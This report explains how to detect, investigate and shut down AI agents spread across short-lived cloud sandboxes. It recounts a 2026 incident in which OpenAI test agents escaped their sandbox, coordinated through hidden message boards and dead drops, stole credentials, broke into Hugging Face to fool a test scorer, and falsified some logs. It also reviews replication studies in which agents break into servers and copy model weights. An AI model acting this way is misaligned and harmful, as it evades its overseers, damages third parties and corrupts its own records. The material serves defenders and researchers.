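# Detecting, investigating and shutting down AI agents that spread across short-lived cloud machines

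## What is short-lived compute, and what does it mean for an agent to spread across it?

Ephemeral compute is computing capacity that exists for only seconds to hours. Cloud providers rent it out over the internet. A customer's software sends a request to create a machine, and a second request or a timer removes it. AI agents are AI models that run in a loop with tools, so they can take many steps on their own. They do much of their work on these short-lived machines because developers who let a model run commands usually want the commands to run somewhere disposable.

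Spreading an agent across short-lived machines becomes a problem when the agent does something it should not. Responders to a computer intrusion have traditionally looked for the machine involved, copied its disk and disconnected it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents acted from many separate test runs, each with its own disposable environment, so disconnecting one machine would not have ended the intrusion.

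### Machines that last minutes

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. One physical server can host many of them, each with its own operating system. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with other containers on the same host. Containers are therefore lighter than virtual machines, so they start quickly and more of them fit on a host, but they are less isolated from each other. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down so that it starts almost as fast as a container.

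A sandbox is any isolated environment for running untrusted code, however it is built. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek runs sandboxes as containers, microVMs or full virtual machines, depending on how much isolation a task needs. With a serverless function, the customer supplies only code, and the provider runs it in response to an event, such as a web request. The code still runs on a machine. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each function environment has its own microVM, with its own kernel, memory and file system.

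Short lifetimes are common among virtual machines and containers, so a short lifetime is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. *LAVA* (2024), a study of how to place virtual machines on servers, found that 88% of those in one production cloud lasted less than an hour, but the rest used 98% of the resources. *Coach* (2025) found a larger share of long-lived machines in another cloud but the same imbalance, with the 28% that lasted over a day using about 96% of the processor time. Containers are even shorter-lived. The security company Sysdig's *2025 Cloud‐Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60% of them lasted a minute or less.

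The environment a serverless function runs in outlasts the function's code, because providers keep it ready for the next request. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues, 2026) compared eight sets of usage records and found that the median function in recent ones runs for 2 to 35 milliseconds. On Huawei's cloud, 90% of environments were gone within 45 seconds. On IBM's, the median environment lasted 284 seconds, but a tenth lasted more than a week.

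Providers also limit how long code can run. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, an ordinary function can run for up to 15 minutes, and AWS ends the environments every few hours even when they are in constant use. AWS raised the limit to 90 minutes for some functions in September 2026 (AWS, 2026). Its "durable" functions, which anyone can buy, are more relevant here because they can run for up to a year by saving their progress and resuming from the last saved point, so no single machine has to last that long.

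The sandboxes sold for AI agents have similar timers. Modal's *Sandboxes* documentation gives a default maximum lifetime of five minutes, which customers can raise to 24 hours. E2B's *sandbox lifetime* also has a five-minute default, after which the service destroys the sandbox unless the customer has chosen to pause it. In June 2026, AWS (2026) introduced microVMs that run code written by users or by AI and that customers can suspend and resume for up to eight hours. Huang and colleagues found that the containers agents used in practice had a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes and the microVMs 15.5 minutes, with one in a hundred lasting over three hours.

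### How software creates and deletes them

All of this runs through the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting machines, accounts and permissions. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which performs a service's main function, such as running a virtual machine after the control plane has launched it. To launch a machine, the control plane finds a physical host with room, attaches a network connection and a disk, generates credentials and applies network rules.

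Before DeepSeek's platform creates or deletes a sandbox, it checks who is making the request and what they are allowed to do. Humans and agents use the same interface. An authorised agent can also set up sub-projects and pass on part of its own allowance, but never more than it holds. A sandbox may last fifteen minutes, but the account behind it lasts much longer, and a lot of what defenders can do depends on that.

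*Readie* (2026), a system for starting agent sandboxes from saved snapshots, had one ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 servers, handles some 3 million sandboxes a day and can create over 5,000 a second. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.13 million sandboxes at Amazon in two weeks, for 122 training runs. Legitimate work can also span several providers, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes needing capacity across multiple locations and providers to run disposable environments. An investigator looking for an agent that uses many short-lived machines on several clouds will therefore also find plenty of paying customers doing the same.

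Deleting a sandbox is less reliable than creating one. Yan and colleagues list three ways a sandbox can outlive the program that ordered it: the program may give up while the sandbox is still starting, the server may report an error after creating the sandbox, or the delete request or its reply may get lost. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes lingered until a final clean-up removed them. A record that a program ordered a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the machine is gone.

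In the same study's sampled training runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model to produce its next action. The model and the program that passed along its commands both ran outside the sandbox, so deleting a sandbox of this kind removes the agent's workspace but leaves the agent running.

### Three kinds of spread

Apart from its workspace, an agent has two main components, the weights and the harness. The weights are the files of numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The three cases below differ in which of these gets copied when an agent spreads.

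With **hosted sessions**, the model stays on the developer's own servers, and many sessions of it work through many machines at once. The July intrusion happened this way. According to OpenAI's technical report on it, agents in separate test runs left notes for one another on an internal server meant for software packages, so that one run could use what another had found.

With a **copied harness**, the harness, instructions and memory move to new machines while the model stays with the company that hosts it. These files are mostly code and text, so a new sandbox can load them within moments. Each copy then calls the model over the internet.

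With **copied weights**, the agent copies the model itself to each new machine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Running it at a useful speed requires specialised processors with enough memory to hold it. The sandboxes in most of Amazon's training tests had 8 gigabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what such a model needs. An agent that spreads this way needs bigger and scarcer machines, and probably needs to keep them for longer.

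| | Hosted sessions | Copied harness | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials that must persist | Logins to the systems the sessions reach | A cloud account or stolen cloud keys, and a key for the model | Rented or stolen access to servers with AI processors |
| Stored state | Notes or files outside the sandbox | A spare copy of harness, instructions and memory | The same, plus a spare copy of the weights |
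| Coordination, if several work together | Any storage that all sessions can reach | A shared store or message channel | A shared store or message channel |
| Access to a model | The developer's servers | An account with a model provider | None needed from outside |
| Who could switch it off | The developer | The model provider, for its own model; cloud providers, account by account | Whoever controls the processors, in each place separately |

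The company that hosts an agent's sessions can stop them all, but only if it knows everything it is running. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the model family involved were shut down by 23 July 2026, four days after the alert that started its investigation, but then found another version of the same family still in use on 29 July. Copied harnesses are harder to stop for good, because an operator cut off by one model provider may be able to use the same harness with another provider's model. If an agent runs on copied weights, the original developer has no way to switch it off.

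Real cases can mix these. For example, an agent might run a copied harness on one cloud and call copied weights on another. Researchers call it autonomous replication when an agent obtains computing resources and sets up working copies of itself without human help. But a human operator can produce the same spread by hand, and the machines look much the same from outside in either case.

Two terms from older computer crime describe how the pieces communicate. Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an operator sends instructions to machines and gets results back. In its simplest form, the machines connect to a server run by the attacker, which defenders can block or seize if they find it. A dead drop is a public place, such as a file host, where one party leaves messages for another to collect later. The two parties never connect to each other, and a message survives the deletion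 of the machine that wrote it. In July the agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face for both purposes. A script on the servers they had broken into fetched commands from the dataset and uploaded results to it. The script contained neither a model nor a harness, so the agents controlled those servers but had not copied themselves onto them, and cleaning the servers would not have removed any of the agents.

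### What a defender does, in order

The incident response guide from NIST, the US standards institute, long taught four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards (Larson, 2025, *NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3*). In April 2025, NIST replaced it with a guide that spreads the work over the six functions of its general cybersecurity framework (NIST, 2025). The practical steps still apply, and six are useful for describing the response to an intruder on rented machines: detection, preservation of evidence, containment, eradication, takedown and attribution.

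In an invented case, somebody has stolen a cloud key from an employee of a furniture wholesaler and set an agent to copy the firm's customer records. The agent is a copied harness running in a rented sandbox. Every four minutes, a small controlling program at a second provider orders a new sandbox, loads the harness and the agent's notes from a storage account, and lets the old sandbox expire. The agent uses 360 sandboxes a day. A commercial model provider hosts the model, and the operator leaves instructions in a text file on a public file host.

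*Detection* comes at 10:00, when the wholesaler's monitoring raises an alert that the employee's key is reading customer tables from an unfamiliar address. Sysdig promotes a benchmark for cloud attacks of five seconds to detect, five minutes to investigate and five minutes to begin a response, which is ambitious for most firms. A team that met it exactly would start to act ten minutes and five seconds after the agent's first suspicious step, and by then the agent would have changed sandboxes two or three times.

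*Preservation* means saving evidence before anybody alters it. The wholesaler has its own logs, which record the key, the times, the tables and a series of addresses. But only the sandbox's provider could copy its disk and memory, and only within the four minutes. DeepSeek's platform can take snapshots of both, and paused sandboxes on E2B don't expire. But somebody has to identify the right sandbox and reach the right person at the provider in time, and I doubt that would happen by telephone.

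*Containment*, which means stopping the intruder from reaching anything more, is the step that goes best here. The wholesaler revokes the stolen key and ends every session opened with it. This works however many sandboxes there are, because they all relied on the same key. Blocking the address from the 10:00 alert would no longer have helped by 10:04.

*Eradication* means removing every foothold, credential and leftover file that would let the intruder return. The wholesaler has to search for whatever the agent created while the key still worked, such as new user accounts or more keys. A search for malicious programs alone can miss these. In the July incident, OpenAI found that some agents could issue themselves new administrator credentials, so they did not need to leave a program behind.

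Everything else belongs to other companies, and *takedown* means persuading them to disable it. The five companies to approach are the sandbox provider, the provider where the controlling program runs, the storage company, the model provider and the file host. If only the sandbox provider acts, the controlling program can continue from a second account with the same notes. Action by the model provider alone stops the agent until the operator finds another key. Criminals relied on replaceable parts long before AI agents existed, for instance in fast flux, which rapidly changes the internet addresses behind a domain name.

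*Attribution*, working out who is responsible, would draw on those five companies' records of payments, sign-ups and logins. Investigators may also find no criminal. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect them to the intrusion until four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

Suppose the wholesaler gets lucky and the sandbox provider has found the right machine by 10:03. If the provider leaves it running, the agent keeps working. Deleting it destroys evidence, because the machine's memory may hold the key for the model, the location of the notes and the address of the operator's text file. Deletion also doesn't stop an operator who can create another machine, and a replacement can be ready in under half a second.

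## What happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face from short-lived sandboxes?

Unlike the wholesaler's case, the July 2026 intrusion had no criminal behind it. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, and hundreds of agents running those models looked for a way to cheat. By 12 July, some of them had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but it took another week for anyone to work out whose agents they were.

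The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at hard problems and to work with other agents.

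About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why.

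Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI kept the ExploitGym sandboxes off the internet, but agents there could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. Agents in many other training and test runs could use the same server, often with the same login. Agents could also write to the server. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it, and over the following days more agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

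On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Stopping it then was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later.

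Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, and scripts that let agents run commands on the server. The responders took the server offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean replacement early on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Replacing the server was a reasonable response to a hack, but the hackers were OpenAI's own test subjects, and OpenAI started them up again. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, an agent reached the internet through it by using a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. The replacement had erased the old notes but could not change the research model, which had trained while the old message board was in use. OpenAI later found that its agents had learned in training to improvise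 channels of this kind. The leaders of incident response did not yet know that the message board existed, although responders had seen it on 27 June.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind one of the most serious alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the new server. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined the exchange. By 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had joined, and they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

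The message board let the agents' work outlast the sandboxes and sessions in which they did it, as the storage account did for the wholesaler's intruder. Each agent had a limited budget, and its sandbox could reset without warning. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Agents also logged resets automatically, so that agents elsewhere could use the information.

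On 9 July agents took control of a container outside OpenAI and used it as a relay and staging post until 13 July. The container belonged to a customer of Modal, the sandbox company, who had published an application that ran code for anyone on the internet, with no login. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that nobody had compromised Modal's platform or its isolation.

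This launchpad gave the campaign a fairly fixed point, even though the sandboxes behind it were short-lived. It also made the attack look simpler from outside, because hundreds of agents that share a relay can look like one busy intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The company's fuller report later that month refers mostly to "the agent", in the singular.

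The agents passed commands and results through paste sites, file hosts, link shorteners, other free web services and public datasets on Hugging Face, instead of setting up their own servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary of Hugging Face's report, mentions more than a hundred single-use addresses on one type of service. A defender who blocks sites with bad reputations would have missed this traffic, because these sites have good reputations. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had used exposed logins to get into four accounts on four outside services. They used one of these as a relay and another for storage.

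On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a malicious dataset caused one of Hugging Face's servers to return its settings, including production credentials. By 16:07 an agent was running commands on Hugging Face's systems.

Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. noze reports that the agents stole the credential for a shared account, which a provisioning error had given administrator rights across several clusters.

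The daily totals in noze's summary add up to 17,613 recovered actions, the same figure as in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the attack.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, setting up a base and channels outside |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
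| 12 July | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

More than a quarter of these actions came before the agents got into Hugging Face, so the total overstates what happened inside the company. It also leaves out anything Hugging Face could not recover.

Much of the attack had stopped before Hugging Face intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including those coordinating the break-in. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because none of the agents had discussed their budgets running out at the same time, but the investigators did not identify it. The remaining agents could still do harm, and some downloaded private Hugging Face source code in the early hours of 13 July. About 5,000 of the recovered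 actions date from 12 and 13 July.

Later that day Hugging Face locked the agents out of its infrastructure and contacted Modal, which led to the launchpad being shut down. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC. As in the wholesaler's case, revoking credentials worked on all the agents at once. One agent posted on the message board that a Hugging Face credential had stopped working. Another mistook an error for a sign that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover.

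Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed. The datasets appeared to be connected to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or software packages.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, and it credits them with first revealing the attack, though only after the agents had had most of a weekend to work. Several of its security tools had produced signals during the attack, but according to noze the company failed to raise their priority or connect them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

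When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had records of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

There had been clues pointing to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. But a request from a well-known customer's network is not obviously an attack, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had reached Hugging Face.

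The alert that led to an answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual requests in the company's own systems, linked to the package server. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and had taken over the machine hosting the package server. One agent solved its assigned task properly at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

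On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files from an account the agents had used on an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

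OpenAI had made a routine request that day to a company whose credentials it had found, and had not asked about the intrusion. The match depended on stolen credentials and an account name, both of which outlast any sandbox. If Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials it had replaced and why, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for some time. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

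### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the attack on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the summary a week later in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's team sorted about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters of related activity, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July.

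The most useful evidence came from outside the company. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad. The team compared these logs, which showed what the agents had been trying to do, with the company's own records of what had happened on its servers. With its own records alone, it would have known much less about the first two days, before the break-in. The method depended on the agents having used one relay for so long, and on someone retrieving the logs before they disappeared.

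The two companies still date some events differently. noze says agents first ran commands with full control of the launchpad's container at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI gives 11:34 for the first confirmed case. noze's time may be more accurate because its account is based on the launchpad's own logs. OpenAI may have confirmed the access later.

Nobody could read this much material by hand in a few days, so Hugging Face first turned to leading commercial models accessed over the internet. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Neither the disclosure nor Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) named the models. According to noze, the later report identifies them as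 Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis did not send any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Hosting AI models is Hugging Face's business, so it had the machines and staff to switch models during an emergency. Most victims would find that much harder. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models for security work.

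Decoding mattered as much as speed because the agents had disguised much of what they sent. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team found after decoding the messages. A team that stopped at the plain search would have unknowingly left three quarters of those credentials unreplaced. Even the larger count is a minimum, because Hugging Face decoded most, but not all, of the payloads (the bundles of code and data the agents sent).

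The logs also contained a lot of misleading material. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, describes them as full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The page therefore recommends rebuilding machines from known clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct an attack path that the agents may partly have imagined. This is good advice for removing the agents, but it is less useful to a company that needs to know which credentials it has lost or whom to warn.

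Two months later, outsiders found a large part of the trail on the open internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how three people at a startup began investigating after they learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product. They found links from a public link-shortening service that held pieces of code. They then scanned millions of addresses, followed the chains of links and recovered over 80,000 payloads, some containing Hugging Face credentials.

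Hugging Face told them that it had known the agents used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links. It also said that the payloads duplicated ones it already had, and that it had revoked the credentials in July. So the discovery probably changed little in Hugging Face's account of the attack. But anybody could have read the material for two months after both companies began cleaning up, and the credentials in it were useless only because Hugging Face had already revoked them.

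### Why agents got back in on 19 July

Some of the 19 July activity came from agents running a different model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as a separate internal model from the same family as its next model, Astra. These agents gained administrator access to the package server within a single test run because earlier agents had left them what they needed.

A server of this kind issues digital passes and recognises genuine ones by a signature made with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can make passes that the server will accept. Earlier agents had stolen the key on 13 July without OpenAI noticing, about five hours before Hugging Face recorded the last action on its side. The agents stored the key in the package server's shared cache, along with the means to unlock it and a program for making passes. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache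 could read it without logging in.

By then, the sandboxes of 13 July no longer mattered. Even if OpenAI had deleted all of them and every account the agents had made, the next agents to search the cache could still have made themselves administrators. A new signing key, which would have invalidated all the old passes, or a clean cache would have prevented this. OpenAI had brought in a clean server on 6 July, after an attack it knew about. It missed the attack a week later, so it had no reason to bring in another.

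In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (small groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts, one of which was about eight hours old. OpenAI also began to rebuild the whole compromised cluster, its database and its storage. It blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied the research sandboxes any outbound network access, and removed the package server from that environment.

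OpenAI took longer to deal with the model itself. By 23 July, every known workload had been stopped and OpenAI had locked down the model's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it found the version it had overlooked, which had little traffic. OpenAI has since moved the model family's weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and begun to change the encryption keys.

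The company was shutting down its own model on machines it controlled, with outside experts helping and its executives watching, and it still took ten days from the 19 July alert to find the last known running version. An outside cloud provider would know far less about what it was looking for.

### What the agents were after, and how far to trust their records

Hugging Face cautiously concluded from the launchpad's logs that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July and repeated it in its August technical report.

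Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after studying about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents on the message board had worked out within hours how to produce the secret string for any task. But the ExploitGym paper led them to expect that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, hoping to fool it.

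As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings they already had, so most of the attack was based on a mistaken assumption.

The second account is more convincing because it draws on what the agents wrote as they worked, little of which Hugging Face had. It also fits the way the attack faded, with one of the main organising agents losing interest once others reported that Hugging Face's systems had no connection to the test. But the two motives overlap. Agents did take datasets of solutions, and 700 agents need not all have had the same aim. The motive affects what a defender needs to protect. A company expecting thieves in search of answers would guard its benchmark files, but these agents also searched source code and internal systems for hints about how somebody else's test worked.

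The accounts also differ over the agents' own records. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found some falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. As far as they could tell, these entries were all small, obvious tests.

These statements may refer to different sets of logs, but an investigator is safer planning around the second. If agents can alter even part of a transcript, investigators need to check it against records the agents cannot reach. Hugging Face had such records for its own servers but not for the launchpad, where the agents had full control of the container.

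The independent investigation had weaknesses, which the investigators describe at length. OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the published text, though it removed little that they considered important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope. The three investigators had six days and far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read it. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

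## Can today's agents copy themselves and keep running on their own?

Current AI models can break into a badly defended server, copy a model onto it and start the copy running, at least when a person tells them to and points them at the server. No published test has shown an agent doing this on the open internet. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy themselves, because OpenAI kept starting new sessions of them.

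Researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself (capability) far more often than whether it would do so without being asked (inclination). They have barely tested whether the copies would last once somebody tried to remove them (survival).

### How researchers test for replication

Most tests divide replication into four parts. The agent first has to obtain compute, by renting a machine or taking one over, and then obtain the model's weights. Next, it has to install the software that runs the model and check that the model responds. Finally, the copy has to persist through restarts, expired accounts and attempts to delete it. Researchers score each part, often using several milestones. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication and persistence on separate scales, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

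High scores on the separate parts do not prove that a model can complete the whole task. If an agent succeeds at each of four independent parts 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time. Separate tests also start each part from a clean state that testers prepared, whereas in a complete run the agent starts each part with whatever it left behind in the previous one.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of complete runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target machine in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse the task. It copied the weights in 32 of them and started the model server in 26, but only 6 of those servers answered a request. Testing only the earlier steps would have made it seem that the model nearly always succeeded.

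A model that fails one part of the process may also still be able to copy itself by avoiding that part. For example, an agent that cannot pass a cloud provider's identity check could use a stolen machine instead.

### Early tests

In 2023, ARC Evals, the organisation now called METR, built four simple agents on GPT-4 and Claude. It gave them twelve tasks that an agent running on its own might need to do, such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reported that the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

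In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that AI systems had crossed the "self-replicating red line". They ran two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, in a harness and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if the model produced a separate running copy with the same functions. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

Critics objected that the agents already had the weights and a machine to run them on, which left only the set-up, mostly ordinary command-line work: copying files, checking port numbers, starting programs and handling errors. There were also few trials. These are good objections to the talk of a red line, but the study did show that models anyone could download in 2024 could do the set-up. In a follow-up the next year, according to Air and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded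 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target machine.

The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. But the score was the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would score above 50%. Allowing ten attempts is fair only if failures have no consequences, such as alerting somebody. The models could rent cloud machines, but they struggled with identity checks and with deployments that had to last.

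Agents' ability to replicate has improved quickly since the first tests. Air and colleagues cite the institute's figures, which show that success on its replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, developers gave this ability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

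### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first study to combine breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. In most runs, the agent worked in one container and the target, another container on the same isolated network, ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. The researchers built four such applications, each with a different common type of flaw. They told the agent, in a single instruction, to break in, find a login and install a full copy of a model and its harness.

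The study tracked eight milestones. Four concerned the break-in: finding the application, getting a login, using it to connect and gaining full control. The other four were finding the model's files, copying them, starting the model server and getting an answer from the new copy. Only runs that reached the last milestone counted as successes.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | All runs | Success rate, excluding refusals |
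|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 | 25 | 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 | 31 | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 | 36 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 | 37 | 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 | 47 | 50 | 0% |
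| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 | 85 | 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents installed copies of Qwen, not of themselves. Their own weights stay on their developers' servers, where the agents could not reach them, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a server and install another developer's model. A successful run produces a Qwen agent, and any further copying would have Qwen's much lower success rate. Anthropic could cut off the Opus agent that started the chain, but this would not stop the Qwen copies.

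An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy itself more easily because its weights are public. In a minority of successful runs, the agents chose on their own to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

Comparisons between the open and closed models are not very reliable because their harnesses differed. The Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent, since one agent would have run out of context (the text a model can take into account at once). The Claude and GPT agents did everything in one session. Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at the handover. It took full control of the target 30 times but started the second agent only 15 times. A better harness might have closed some of the gap with Opus 4.6. The improvement within each family is more convincing because the harness stayed the same. Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81%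 in nine months.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set each to attack a new target with a different security flaw. Excluding refusals, these second hops succeeded 9% of the time, and third hops 6%. If each copy had only one try, about one attempt in 900 would get through all three hops. But a real agent could try again, and would need only one success at each hop.

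In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, running on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. The researchers then stopped it. The agent never had to look for targets, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next one.

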